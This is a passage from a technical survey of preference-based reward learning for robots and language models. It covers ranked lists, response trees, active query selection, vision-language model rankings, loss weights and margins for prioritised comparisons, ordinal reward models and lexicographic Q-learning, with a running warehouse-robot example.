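LiRE was tested on eight tasks from Meta-World, a benchmark in which a simulated robot arm does things such as pressing buttons and opening drawers. A program supplied the answers by comparing the true rewards of two segments, and labelled the segments equal if the difference was small. The table shows the average success rate over the eight tasks.

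| Method | Formula for the answers | 500 answers | 1,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate pairs | Bradley–Terry | 40% | 44% |
| SeqRank | Bradley–Terry | 50% | 54% |
| SeqRank | Linear | 62% | 67% |
| LiRE | Linear | 75% | 83% |

LiRE's second change, the linear formula, gives every segment a positive score and sets the probability of preferring the first of two segments to that segment's share of their total score, $R_1/(R_1+R_2)$. This is equivalent to replacing the usual score with its exponential, so scores of 0, 1 and 2 become 1, 2.7 and 7.4. Differences between good segments therefore count for more when the agent trains.

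How much each change contributes depends on the task. When the robot had to close a box, separate pairs with the usual formula led to success 10% of the time. The linear formula alone raised this to 11%, lists alone to 23%, and both together to 52%. When it had to turn a dial, the linear formula alone raised success from 50% to 77%, and lists added only two more percentage points. When it had to sweep an object, LiRE did no better than separate pairs.

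LiRE obtained 11.3 pairs per answer and used 0.47 new segments per answer, compared with 2.2 and 1.0 for SeqRank. Much of LiRE's high pair count comes from ties. Without ties, 100 answers are guaranteed to sort only 26 segments, which gives 325 pairs, or 3.3 per answer. LiRE's lists contained about 47 segments each, but these formed only about nine groups of tied segments, and placing a new segment among nine groups takes at most four answers. The pair count also includes pairs of tied segments, which give less information about which behaviour to reward.

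Counting more pairs as ties can hurt performance. When Choi and colleagues raised the largest difference that counted as a tie, LiRE's success rate fell, on one task to about the level reached with separate pairs.

They also tested the trade-off between long lists and variety, by dividing 500 answers into lists of different lengths.

| Answers per list | Pressing a button | Pulling a lever |
|---|---|---|
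| 1 (separate pairs) | 37% | 70% |
| 10 | 54% | 70% |
| 50 | 71% | 93% |
| 100 | 67% | 96% |
| 500 (one list) | 78% | 99% |

The single long list did best on both tasks, although it showed the fewest segments. Results on the button task vary by up to 19 points between training runs, so the smaller differences there are weak evidence. Each task also takes place in one simple scene. A warehouse robot encounters many more kinds of situation, so its reward model could suffer more from a lack of variety in the segments.

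In the only experiment with human feedback, which was small, one of the researchers gave 200 answers for each method on the button task. With the linear formula, success rates were 43% for separate pairs, 74% for SeqRank and 91% for LiRE. This suggests that the gain does not depend on simulated answers, but the researcher knew the methods and the experiment covered only one task.

Sorting also prevents people from working on one list at the same time, because each question depends on the previous answer. They can each build their own list, but then no one compares clips from different lists.

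### When the answers are inconsistent

To sort the list, the program assumes that someone who prefers B to D and D to A also prefers B to A. This assumption fails if her preferences are circular, and it can also fail when she makes ordinary mistakes. If her answers follow the Bradley–Terry formula and three runs score 2, 1 and 0, separate answers about all three pairs will contradict each other about one time in eight. Binary insertion never asks a question whose answer could contradict earlier ones, so no one can tell from the finished list whether she answered carefully.

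One mistake can also produce many wrong pairs. Suppose a list has 15 clips and the new clip is better than all of them. The program first compares it with the eighth clip, and the operator clicks on the wrong one. If she answers correctly from then on, the new clip ends up just below the eighth, and eight pairs are wrong. The same mistake on a separate question would make one pair wrong. However, people mostly make mistakes when two clips are about equally good. If the new clip belonged just above the eighth, the same mistake would put it one place too low and make only one pair wrong.

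To test this, Choi and colleagues reversed up to 30% of the simulated answers at random, regardless of how close the pair was. The success rate fell less with LiRE than with separate pairs. On the lever task, LiRE with 30% of its answers reversed did better than separate pairs with none reversed.

Ties cause a different kind of inconsistency. LiRE treats two clips as equal if each is equal to a third. Suppose three runs deliver 6, 8 and 10 parcels, and the operator ignores differences of up to 2. The list starts with the 8-parcel run, and the 6-parcel run joins its group. If the program compares the 10-parcel run with the 8-parcel run, the 10-parcel run also joins the group, and the program records 6 and 10 as equal. If it compares the 10-parcel run with the 6-parcel run instead, it places the 10-parcel run above both. The list therefore depends on which member of the group the program picks.

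An engineer can check for such problems by asking the operator about a few of the pairs whose order the program only inferred. A list of 16 clips built from 49 answers has 71 such pairs. If the operator disagrees with the inferred order for several of the first ten, the engineer should build shorter lists or go back to separate questions.

### Responses that share a beginning

Ranked lists change the questions asked about the clips but not the clips themselves. *Reward Generalization in RLHF* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) changes how the compared items are generated. It deals with language models, where people or other models compare responses to a prompt. The model normally writes each response independently, but in this method it writes a tree of responses.

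1. The prompt forms the root of the tree.
2. The program picks a point in the tree that needs another branch, and the language model completes the response from there.
3. The program cuts the new text into pieces, one for each remaining level, and adds them as a branch.
4. It repeats this until every point above the bottom level has the full number of branches.

Each path from the root to the bottom is a complete response. A tree with three levels and two branches at every point produces eight responses from 14 pieces of text, whereas eight independent responses would need 24. The program then draws random pairs from the eight for comparison. Unlike this tree of responses, HERON's comparison tree organises the criteria for judging the data.

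If two responses share their first half, a preference between them must come from the second half. The same would apply to robot runs that branch from the same moment, because the rewards for the shared steps cancel in the Bradley–Terry formula. A simulator can easily return to an earlier state, but Katkuri and colleagues chose not to rely on this in their robot experiments because returning a physical robot and its surroundings to exactly the same state is difficult.

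Qiu and colleagues analyse the reward model as a network of responses, linked by comparisons and by similarities already encoded in the language model. The reward model estimates how much better one response is than another by following the links between them, and uncertainty builds up with each link. Qiu and colleagues derive upper bounds on the average uncertainty after $n$ comparisons.

Trees have the lower limit when the task is very diverse and the similarity links remain uncertain, which Qiu and colleagues identify with having little preference data. The limits then differ by a factor of

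$$\frac{(\log n)^{1-\alpha}}{\log\log n},$$

where $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, describes how quickly groups of responses become more uniform as one divides them more finely. If the similarity links become almost certain, the result reverses, and independent responses have the lower limit by a factor of $(\log n)^{2\alpha/(2+\alpha)}$. For less diverse tasks, the two limits grow in the same way.

The advantage of trees grows very slowly. At 20,000 comparisons and $\alpha = 0.5$, the expression is 1.4, and the analysis leaves out constant factors that could be larger than this. A lower upper bound on uncertainty also doesn't prove that the actual uncertainty is lower. The theory gives a reason to try trees, but the case for using them depends on experiments.

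Qiu and colleagues tested models with 7 billion parameters on conversation, dialogue summarisation and school mathematics. GPT-4 labelled about 20,000 pairs for each task and each way of producing responses. The researchers then trained a model against each reward model and had GPT-4 compare the results. The model trained with tree data won 74% of comparisons in conversation, 63% in mathematics and 58% in summarisation, an average of 65%.

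GPT-4 both labelled the data and evaluated the results, so a reward model that had learned GPT-4's labelling tendencies would have had an advantage. However, this applies to both methods, and Qiu and colleagues report that a comparison against ground-truth labels led to the same conclusion.

Trees can also reduce how much a person has to read, because the responses share a beginning. If the person skips it, the rest is on average 21% shorter than an independent response. The reduction was about a quarter for conversations and mathematics, and zero for summaries. No people took part in the experiments, so nobody has measured how much time this saves.

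### Asking where the answer is uncertain

So far, chance has decided which clips the operator sees. The 2017 loop already tried to do better by picking pairs on which several reward models disagreed, with mixed results. A more careful criterion is information gain, the amount that an answer is expected to reveal about the reward model:

$$I = H(y) - \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[H(y \mid \theta)\big].$$

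Here $y$ is the operator's answer and $\theta$ is one of the reward models that fit her earlier answers. $H$ is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits and is 1 for a fair coin toss. The first term is the uncertainty about her answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain even if the correct reward model were known, because people answer inconsistently.

Suppose there are two equally plausible reward models. The table shows the probability each gives that the operator prefers the first clip.

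| First model | Second model | Information gain |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0 bits |
| 30% | 70% | 0.12 bits |
| 60% | 99% | 0.21 bits |
| 5% | 95% | 0.71 bits |

Both models predict 50% for the first pair, so her answer can't tell them apart. A program that chose pairs only by uncertainty would still rate the first pair as highly as the last, because the average prediction is 50% for both. Choosing by the widest disagreement would slightly favour the second pair over the third. Information gain favours the third, because the second model predicts one answer there with near certainty, and the other answer would be strong evidence against it.

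Estimating information gain requires many plausible reward models, and training a separate neural network for each is slow. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) avoids this with a method called PreferenceEKF. The method first trains one network on a small set of labelled pairs and records how its weights change. It then keeps the 200 main directions of change and tracks uncertainty only along these. After each answer, an extended Kalman filter updates the estimate in a single step, without going back over earlier answers. The program can then draw a hundred plausible reward models with little computation.

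Zhou and Biyik tested PreferenceEKF on 12 tasks with 60 questions each, not counting the initial set. They simulated the answers with the Bradley–Terry formula. PreferenceEKF predicted new answers at least as well as four other methods, and trained about five times faster than an ensemble of five networks. Information gain was the only criterion for choosing questions that did at least as well as random selection for all five methods.

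Although some reward models made better predictions than others, the policies trained on them all performed about equally well, on par with or slightly below policies trained on the true reward. The tasks come from D4RL, a collection of recorded trajectories that Choi and colleagues avoided because offline algorithms can learn good policies from it even with a completely wrong reward. Similar results on D4RL are therefore weak evidence about which reward model was best.

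Real answers were also harder to predict. None of the methods predicted crowd workers' answers well, which Zhou and Biyik attribute to differences between people. PreferenceEKF assumes that all answers reflect one person's preferences.

### Giving the operator better clips to compare

Choosing questions well helps little if all the clips look alike. At the start of training, a robot that acts at random may barely move, so the operator often sees two equally useless clips. PEBBLE (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) addressed this with unsupervised pre-training, the kind of initial exploration that LEMUR also uses. During this phase, the agent earns a temporary reward for reaching states unlike those it has already visited.

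Like LEMUR, PEBBLE relabels past experience whenever the reward model changes. The agent can then learn from the stored steps again, so it needs less new experience.

*UBP2* (Nabail, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) goes further and lets uncertainty guide the agent for as long as it can ask questions. The agent learns a model of how its surroundings respond to its actions and uses it to simulate trajectories. It prefers those with a high predicted reward, but adds a bonus where its models of the reward, the surroundings or the long-term value disagree. It takes the first action of the best trajectory and then plans again. Once it has used up its questions, it stops planning and follows an ordinary policy.

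The test covered ten Meta-World tasks, using between 500 simulated answers for closing a door and 10,000 for using a hammer. Averaged over all of training, UBP2 succeeded 76% of the time. A version without the uncertainty bonuses and the method for choosing pairs reached 63%, and two earlier methods reached 61% and 62%. These averages include early training, so they favour methods that learn quickly and don't show how good the final policies were. Success on the hammer task averaged only 30%, even with 10,000 answers.

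Part of UBP2's gain comes from how it chooses pairs. Without its selection rule, average success fell from 76% to 69%. According to the published algorithm, each pair's score is the average predicted probability that the first clip wins plus the spread between the models' predictions. Surprisingly, this rule can favour pairs whose winner the models already agree on. If all models give the first clip a 99% chance, the pair scores 0.99. If one model predicts 5% and another 95%, the pair scores only 0.95, although its answer would reveal far more. Nabail and colleagues still found that this rule did better on hard tasks than choosing by disagreement or entropy, perhaps because pairs with an obvious winner usually include a good clip, from which the reward model can learn what success looks like.

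### Rankings from a vision-language model

Having a model answer instead also saves the operator's time. A vision-language model takes images and text, so it can judge pictures of a robot against a written description of the task. Earlier researchers used such models to compare pairs of images. In August 2026, Katkuri and colleagues had a vision-language model rank three, four or five images at once, and trained the reward model on the rankings with the Plackett–Luce formula.

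In each round, the robot makes one attempt of at most 500 steps, and the program stores an image from every step. The program then draws random images from all those stored so far and asks the model, GPT-5.6 Luna, to rank them by progress on the task. If the answer is not a valid ranking, the program discards it. Finally, it updates the reward model and the policy. As in PEBBLE, the robot explores without a reward before the first ranking.

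On each of the three Meta-World tasks tested, at least one of the three ranking lengths did at least about as well as the methods based on pairs. The best Plackett–Luce configuration reached an average final success rate of 86%. But picking the best of three lengths after seeing the results favours rankings, because one of the three can come out ahead by luck, and pairs have only one length. The Plackett–Luce formula also had no clear advantage over splitting the same rankings into pairs. On two of the three tasks, one of these two approaches had the highest average success among the preference-based methods.

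Rankings could still reduce the number of requests needed to collect labels. In a preliminary comparison by Katkuri and colleagues, the Plackett–Luce method used one request to the labelling model per round, while two pairwise methods used four and eight. The extra effort of ranking matters less for a model, which doesn't tire, than for a person, but images that look alike are still hard to order.

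A single image shows only the present moment, which is the main limitation for an operator with priorities. A picture of the warehouse robot next to its last parcel shows that it has nearly finished, but not whether it hit a shelf on the way or how much energy it used. A ranking by visible progress could therefore place a run with a collision first. Video would show the collision, but a single ranking would still mix the operator's criteria. Choi and colleagues suggest building a separate ranked list for each dimension of a preference, which would also suit rankings made by a model. The engineer could then put the lists in the operator's order of importance, but each criterion would need its own set of questions.

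## Fitting one reward model to comparisons from several levels

Labelling runs with a comparison tree or having a person rank them on each criterion gives the engineer pairs of runs, each with a winner and the priority level that decided it. The usual next step is to fit the reward model to all the pairs with one Bradley–Terry loss. That loss uses only the winner and the loser, so a pair decided by a collision counts as much as one decided by a few units of energy.

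### How a good fit can hide a wrong priority

Suppose collisions determine the preferred run in 50 of 1,000 labelled pairs of warehouse runs, and parcels delivered or energy used determine it in the other 950. The runs with collisions involved faster driving, so they also delivered more parcels. A reward model that ignores collisions can then reach 95% accuracy by ordering all 950 lower-level pairs correctly and all 50 collision pairs wrongly.

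Its loss can also be low. If the two scores differ by 3 points in every pair, the loss is 0.05 on a correctly ordered pair and 3.05 on a wrongly ordered one, which averages 0.20. A second model that orders all 1,000 pairs correctly, but with gaps of only 1 point, has an average loss of 0.31. An engineer who chooses the model with the lower loss would therefore pick the one that ignores collisions.

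Longer training often helps. The 50 wrong pairs already account for about half of the total correction to the first model, so that model will start to use collisions if it can detect them. The error is more likely to last if collisions are hard to detect in the model's input, if training stops early, or if the labels contradict each other.

*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) traces the problem to the Bradley–Terry model, which gives a large improvement and a small one the same importance if people choose both equally often. This always happens with a comparison tree, because the run with fewer collisions wins every time, and so does the run that uses less energy when the runs tie on the other criteria.

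The engineer can at least record the deciding level, as Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) did in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*. They had four language models answer 100 questions about criminal law in Victoria, Australia, with six sets of retrieved passages for each question. Another model judged the responses. If the passages contained the evidence, an attempted answer beat a refusal, and the next criteria were faithfulness to the passages, correctness and completeness. If the evidence was missing, a refusal beat an attempt and no other criterion counted. Of 3,600 pairs, 1,220 had a winner. The researchers then trained with Direct Preference Optimization, whose loss, like the Bradley–Terry loss, does not use the deciding level.

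A model trained on preferences that follow an ordered rule can still learn a simpler one, such as judging responses by length. Franzone and colleagues found that most models favoured shorter responses before this training, and that length differences also biased the training data. Balancing the lengths improved the results substantially. The best mixture of data raised accuracy by up to 25.6 percentage points over the original model.

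### Cycles from thresholds

Sometimes the thresholds produce a cycle, so no reward model can fit all the labels. In the earlier example from Hüyük and colleagues, with both thresholds at 1, the runs are X = (−0.6, 2), Y = (0, 0) and Z = (0.6, −2).

| Pair | First criterion | Second criterion | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| X and Y | tie (0.6 apart) | X by 2 | X |
| Y and Z | tie (0.6 apart) | Y by 2 | Y |
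| Z and X | Z by 1.2 | | Z |

Hüyük and colleagues state that each winner has a probability above 0.5 in their probabilistic model, but in the first two pairs their formula gives the winner about 0.48 and the loser 0.42, with ties making up the rest. The preferences still form a cycle, and the table omits noise to show it more clearly.

A Bradley–Terry model trained equally on the three pairs gives all three runs the same score. The differences R(X) − R(Y), R(Y) − R(Z) and R(Z) − R(X) always add up to zero, so raising one above zero pushes at least one other below zero, which adds more loss than it removes. The lowest average loss is therefore 0.69 per pair, the same as giving each preference a probability of 0.5.

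In practice the pairs won't be equally common. Suppose that for every pair like Z and X, the data contain ten like X and Y and ten like Y and Z. The loss is then lowest when X scores 2.2 points above Y and Y scores 2.2 points above Z. With these scores, the model ranks 20 of every 21 pairs as labelled, but it gives X an almost 99% probability of beating Z, although Z is better on the more important criterion.

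Giving the pair of Z and X ten times the weight makes all the scores equal again. With a hundred times the weight, the order becomes Z, Y, X, which satisfies the top priority but contradicts all 20 other labels. No weight on that pair produces the order Z, X, Y, which would contradict only ten labels. The engineer can get that order by removing the ten labels that put Y above Z.

Breaking a cycle never requires removing a pair decided by the first criterion. In each of these pairs, the winner has a strictly higher value on that criterion, so these pairs alone cannot form a cycle. Every cycle therefore includes a pair decided at a lower level, and the program can remove that pair instead.

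*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) uses a similar removal step for rewards that are weighted sums of features. Its cycles come from votes, because majorities can prefer one response to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first.

1. The program removes enough majority preferences to break every cycle, but never one on which all the voters agree.
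2. It looks for feature weights that put the winner of each remaining pair ahead by at least a fixed margin. Where the weighted sum can't do this, the program adds a correction to the score of an individual response.
3. It keeps the total of these corrections small. Since nobody has corrections for new responses, it also penalises pairs in which the weighted sum alone falls short of the margin.

The main experiment used 500 questions, with five people ranking four statements on each. The weighted sum put 1.39% of the remaining pairs in the wrong order, compared with 17.51% for a weighted sum trained with the Bradley–Terry loss. On pairs where all five people agreed, the rates were 0.44% and 2.24%. These rates cover only the pairs that the program had to fit, not those it removed, and having 768 features for 2,000 statements also makes a close fit easier. The results are good evidence that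 training with the Bradley–Terry loss can fail to fit labels that another method fits, but they don't show how well either reward would rank new statements.

### Weights and margins for each level

An engineer who knows which level settled a pair can give each level its own weight $\lambda_\ell$ and margin $m_\ell$:

$$L = -\sum_{(\tau_w,\,\tau_l)} \lambda_\ell \,\log \sigma\big(R(\tau_w) - R(\tau_l) - m_\ell\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

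With a weight of 1 and a margin of 0, this is the Bradley–Terry loss, and a pair with a score difference of 1 has a loss of 0.31. Raising the margin to 1 increases that pair's loss to 0.69, because the score difference no longer exceeds the margin.

Weights and margins act on different pairs. The table shows the strength of the correction for one pair. A negative difference means the model ranks the pair in the wrong order.

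| Score difference | Ordinary loss | Weight of 2 | Margin of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.95 | 1.91 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.12 |

A weight of 2 doubles the correction for every pair. A margin barely changes the correction for a pair that the model ranks badly wrong, but it keeps widening the reward gap in pairs already ranked correctly. In those pairs, a margin of $m$ works like a weight of $e^m$, so a margin of 3 is similar to a weight of 20. A weight is therefore the more direct remedy if the model fails to penalise collisions, and a margin is more direct if it ranks them correctly but with too small a gap.

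Drawing more training pairs from a level has the same average effect as giving that level a larger weight. In the example with 50 collision pairs out of 1,000, a weight of 19 gives them the same total influence as the other 950. Since a comparison tree labels pairs automatically, the program can also look for more collision pairs. If 20 runs out of 1,000 have one collision and the rest have none, there are 19,600 pairs decided by collisions. But the same 20 runs appear in all of them, and if most of those collisions happened in one aisle, the reward model may learn to avoid that aisle.

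Bukharin and colleagues suggest using the deciding level as a measure of preference strength and adding weights or margins to HERON's loss accordingly. They left this for future work and trained with the same loss for every level.

Under their suggestion, whoever sets the margin also decides how much risk of a collision an extra delivery is worth, a decision that ranking the signals was supposed to spare the operator. With the earlier scores of 3 for B, 2 for D and 0 for C, the robot will give up a certain D for a chance of B even if the risk of C's collision is as high as one in three. A margin that pushes C down to −7 lowers that limit to one in ten. Lowering it to one in a thousand requires C to be 1,000 points below B while D stays 1 point below B.

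There is also a theoretical case for weights based on reliability rather than importance. Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, consider labels from $M$ sources, such as annotators. Over $K$ rounds, each source's answer probabilities deviate from the true ones by at most $\omega$ in total. A learner that treats every label as correct can fall short of the best policy by around $\omega\sqrt{K}$, whereas their weighted method falls short by around $\sqrt{K/M} + \omega$. For 10,000 rounds, four sources and $\omega = 20$, that is 2,000 against 70, leaving out constant factors. Such weights would suit a warehouse where one sensor misreports energy use, but they don't justify counting collisions more than parcels when both are measured accurately.

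### When the labels contain no noise

The error-free labels of a comparison tree let scores grow without limit, and they also affect the relative spacing of the runs' scores. If the reward model can score each of the robot's four runs freely, and training only lightly penalises large scores, the scores of B, D, A and C end up about evenly spaced. The gap between A and C, which differ by a collision, is then about as large as the gap between D and A, which differ by 10 units of energy.

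Weights and margins do little to change this once the scores are large. A weight of 20 on the collision pairs widens their gap by roughly $\ln 20$, or 3 points, and a margin of 3 does about the same. Three extra points matter if the other gaps are 1 point, but hardly at all if they are 30. The engineer therefore has to limit the scores first, for example with a stronger penalty on large ones, and then choose margins that suit the smaller range.

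Another way to limit the gaps is to train on soft labels, which treat the winner as better with a probability of, say, 95% instead of 100%. The loss is then lowest at a gap of 2.9 points and rises beyond it. The 2017 loop's similar allowance for random answers does not limit the gap, because the loss on a correct pair keeps falling as the gap grows.

### Keeping or dropping ties

Franzone and colleagues discarded every tied pair, about two thirds of the total, and HERON also discards ties. The remaining data doesn't train the reward model to give equally good runs similar scores, so it may score them differently because of something irrelevant, such as the part of the warehouse they took place in.

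The alternative is to keep the tied pairs and give each order half the weight, as in the 2017 loop. This also keeps the gaps between scores finite. Suppose three runs deliver 6, 8 and 10 parcels, use the same energy, and the threshold is 2 parcels. The middle run ties with both others, and the run with 10 parcels beats the run with 6. If the program drops the ties, training on the one remaining pair pushes the scores of those two runs apart without limit. If it keeps them, the loss is lowest when neighbouring runs score 0.76 points apart. Since ties hardly mattered in the HERON experiments, the benefit may be small when many other pairs connect the same runs.

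### Answers that say how much better

The person who compares the runs can also say how strong her preference is, for example by calling one run "slightly better" or "much better" than the other. Developers of language models collect many such graded answers. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways to use them: margins, as in the language model Llama 2 (2023); a weight that multiplies the loss, as in HelpSteer2 (2024); and soft labels.

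| Grade | Margin in Llama 2 | Weight in HelpSteer2 | Soft label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest | 3 | 3 | 95% |
| Second | 2 | 2 | 85% |
| Third | 1 | 1 | 75% |
| Fourth | 0 | | 65% |

When the model scores the preferred response 1 point higher and the person chose the strongest grade, the loss is 2.13 with the margin, 0.94 with the weight and 0.36 with the soft label.

Soft labels set a target for the gap, which is 2.9, 1.7, 1.1 or 0.6 points depending on the grade. These targets can conflict if the engineer uses soft labels for priority levels. Suppose pairs decided by parcels get 85% and pairs decided by energy get 75%. B should then be 1.7 points above D, and D 1.1 points above A, which puts B 2.8 points above A. But the pair of B and A is also decided by parcels, so its target is 1.7. Margins avoid this conflict because they only set a minimum gap.

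Afsharrad and colleagues object that all these numbers are arbitrary, since they aren't based on a model of how people choose a grade, and that the numbers must be retuned whenever the grades change. They propose learning the numbers instead with ordinal regression, a standard statistical method for ordered categories. Cut-offs divide the range of possible score differences between two responses into one section per grade. The method assumes that a person perceives the difference with a random error and chooses the grade for the section in which the perceived difference falls. Training fits the cut-offs together with the reward model.

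For example, with cut-offs at −2, −0.5, 0.5 and 2, a score difference of 1 leads to these answers.

| Answer | Probability |
|---|---|
| Much better | 27% |
| Slightly better | 35% |
| About equal | 20% |
| Slightly worse | 14% |
| Much worse | 5% |

Ties have a section of their own here, so the program neither drops them nor splits them into halves.

On unseen data, the predicted grade was within one step of the person's answer about 85% of the time. This measure is lenient, since predicting "about equal" when the person answered "slightly better" counts as correct. The method matched or beat the older approaches across benchmarks for chat, reasoning and safety. Even with learned cut-offs, scores can still grow without limit. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that if the model can place every training example in its correct section, no finite solution is best, so training needs a penalty on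 large values.

An engineer could also grade each pair by the level that decides it, with "much better" for pairs decided by collisions. The reward gap would then have to exceed the top cut-off in every pair decided by collisions and stay below it in every pair decided by parcels, even if one run delivered 20 more parcels. A reward that met both conditions would follow the strict order, but it would need the very large differences between weights that make such rewards hard to learn.

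*ResponseRank* (2025) requires only the order of the grades within a group. It sorts the group's comparisons from the strongest preference to the weakest and applies the Plackett–Luce formula to their score differences. If A's win over C on collisions ranks above B's win over D on parcels, the loss is lower when A's score exceeds C's by more than B's exceeds D's. A comparison in a group of its own gets the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, so the engineer can mix graded and ungraded answers.

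*When Less Is More* (2025) argues that binary answers can recover a ranking better than graded ones. Its data from sports, film ratings and language models also indicate that strong preferences are rarer than weak ones. If the same holds for an operator, her grades will mostly add the distinction between "equal" and "slightly better", which is also where people are least consistent.

### A reward model with nine grades

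*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) builds the grades into the reward model. Its ordinal probabilistic reward model is a language model that reads a prompt and one response and predicts a grade from 1 to 9. The probabilities it assigns to the nine digits form a distribution over grades. The preferred response $y_w$ beats the other response $y_l$ with the probability that a grade drawn from its distribution is higher:

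$$P(y_w \succ y_l) = \sum_{i=1}^{9} p_w(i) \sum_{j<i} p_l(j).$$

If the preferred response is equally likely to get a 7 or an 8, and the other a 6 or a 7, the preferred one scores higher in three of the four combinations and ties in one, so its probability of winning is 75%. Training raises this probability by moving the preferred response's grade towards 9 and the other's towards 1. The grades cannot pass these limits, however consistent the labels are. When another program needs a single reward, it uses the average grade. Using the most likely grade instead produced so many ties that performance fell by 8.7% to 17.5%.

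An extension adds labels for absolute quality. Bad responses should score 1 to 3, normal ones 4 to 6 and good ones 7 to 9. If training only required grades in the correct ranges, it would stop separating a good response from a bad one once both were in range. The extension therefore also counts some combinations of grades outside the ranges, so that training keeps moving the two apart.

The researchers trained models with 7 to 72 billion parameters on 130,000 preference pairs. The 32-billion-parameter model averaged 74.2% over four benchmarks, compared with 71.3% for GPT-4o, the best of the earlier models tested. Those models had different training data, so a better test of the method is to train the same 32-billion-parameter model with the Bradley–Terry loss. That version did 1.1% to 2.1% worse. Adding the quality labels lowered the average slightly, to 73.9%, but raised the score on the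 benchmark for correct answers from 66.1% to 67.3%. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* attributes the mixed result to errors in the quality labels, most of which came from an AI model.

The quality labels brought the model's confidence closer to its accuracy. The average gap between the two fell from 10.6% to 5.2%. The original language model, before this training, had a gap of 26.7%.

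One experiment also tests weighting comparisons by strength. It used 31,000 role-play examples with quality labels, first alone and then with the same amount of general data without quality labels. One baseline multiplied the Bradley–Terry loss by 10 when a good response was compared with a bad one, by 3 for neighbouring quality levels and by 1 for equal quality. The paper calls this multiplier a margin, but its formula uses it as a weight. The scores are averages of four measures on 500 test questions.

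| Method | Role-play data only | With general data |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry loss | 63.5 | 66.3 |
| Bradley–Terry loss with weights | 64.2 | 67.9 |
| Nine grades, no quality labels | 64.3 | 68.1 |
| Nine grades and quality labels | 65.4 | 70.2 |

Weighting helped in both cases, by 0.7 and 1.6 points. The nine-grade model did as well without the quality labels as the weighted loss did with them. The smaller differences are weak evidence because there are no figures for how much results vary between training runs. The weights also reflect how far apart two responses are in quality, not which criterion separates them.

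For the warehouse robot, an engineer could reserve grades 1 to 3 for runs with a collision and 4 to 9 for the rest. A collision-free run would then always score higher than a run with a collision, however many parcels the latter delivered. But a scale that ends at 1 limits how low a collision can be graded. If B scores 9, D scores 7 and C scores 1, a robot that maximises the average grade will still try for B rather than settle for D whenever the risk of ending up with C is below one in four.

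## Training the policy without losing the priorities

Once the comparisons are labelled, the priorities can still get lost when the engineer trains a policy. She can train the robot on a single learned reward, or keep a separate reward for each priority level and optimise them in order. If the agent is a language model, she can also skip the reward model and train directly on the labelled pairs.

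### A single reward and repeated rounds

HERON trains the policy on one learned reward. Any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can do this, so the engineer needs no special software. But a single reward turns strict priorities back into trade-offs, as in the earlier example of the robot that gambles on run B.

The reward model also becomes outdated as the robot's behaviour changes. Bukharin and colleagues found that its accuracy dropped sharply at step 1,000, when a trained policy replaced the random one. Until then, the reward model had learned only from random behaviour.

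This could happen in the warehouse. A robot that drives at random hits things often, so collisions decide most of the pairs. After some training, few runs have a collision, and most pairs are decided by parcels delivered and energy used. The reward model has been trained on few labels of that kind, and those came from runs in which the robot delivered hardly anything.

The remedy is to repeat the whole procedure, from labelling to policy training, with trajectories from the new policy. For simple control tasks such as the pendulum, Bukharin and colleagues updated the reward model every 400 steps. For traffic lights, they made each gap between updates 1.3 times as long as the last. (Their formula puts the time step in the exponent, but they presumably meant the number of updates so far.) If the gaps are 100, 130, 169 steps and so on, the 9,000 steps of training contain 12 updates, compared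 with 90 at a fixed gap of 100. Most of the 12 come early, when the policy changes fastest.

Repeated rounds can put the top priority at risk. As the robot improves, new pairs that differ in collisions become rare. A reward model trained only on the latest pairs can lose what it learned about collisions, and the robot may then start to drive faster again. The engineer should therefore keep some early runs in the training data.

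### Choosing actions level by level

An algorithm that never adds the priority levels together doesn't need weights to trade them off, but it does need a reward for each level. Signals that the robot measures at every step, such as collisions and energy use, can serve as rewards directly. The engineer has to fit a separate reward model for each criterion that only people can judge, such as how considerately the robot behaves towards staff, using answers about that criterion alone.

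Many of these algorithms build on Q-learning. For every state $s$ and action $a$, Q-learning estimates a value $Q(s,a)$, the total future reward if the agent takes that action now and the best actions afterwards. After each step, the program moves the estimate towards

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a'),$$

where $r$ is the reward received and $s'$ the next state.

In 1998 Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári adapted this to ordered objectives. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Tercan and Prabhu, 2024) describes their method. Every objective except the last has a threshold, and values beyond the threshold count as equal to it. In each state, the agent keeps the actions with the best capped value on the first objective, then the best of those on the second, and so on. When the agent updates the values for a lower objective, it considers only the future actions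 that the higher objectives allow.

Suppose the warehouse robot reaches a junction with three ways to go.

| Way | Expected collisions | Expected parcels |
|---|---|---|
| Main aisle | 0.01 | 6 |
| Side aisle | 0.04 | 8 |
| Short cut | 0.20 | 12 |

If the target is at most 0.05 collisions, the two aisles tie, and the robot takes the side aisle because it yields more parcels. Without a target, the robot takes the main aisle.

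Other algorithms use a threshold, here meaning the largest shortfall from the best action that still counts as a tie. With a threshold of 0.02 collisions, only the main aisle qualifies. Tercan and Prabhu compare a target to asking for a trip that takes at most 30 minutes, and a threshold to accepting a trip up to 20% slower than the fastest one. Targets can't produce the cycles that thresholds cause in a comparison tree, because each policy's capped value is a fixed number. But the operator has to know roughly what is achievable before setting a target.

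### Where level-by-level learning fails

Q-learning values count only future rewards, which causes problems when a target applies to the whole run. Suppose the operator wants at least ten parcels delivered per run and then the lowest possible energy use. A robot that has already delivered nine needs only one more. But the program assigns a value of 1 to delivering one more parcel and 10 to delivering ten more, so only the second option appears to meet the target, and the robot wastes energy on nine unnecessary deliveries.

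According to Tercan and Prabhu, Vamplew and colleagues found that the 1998 method did worse than a weighted sum when rewards arrived during the run instead of at the end. It did much better when no weighted sum could select the best compromises.

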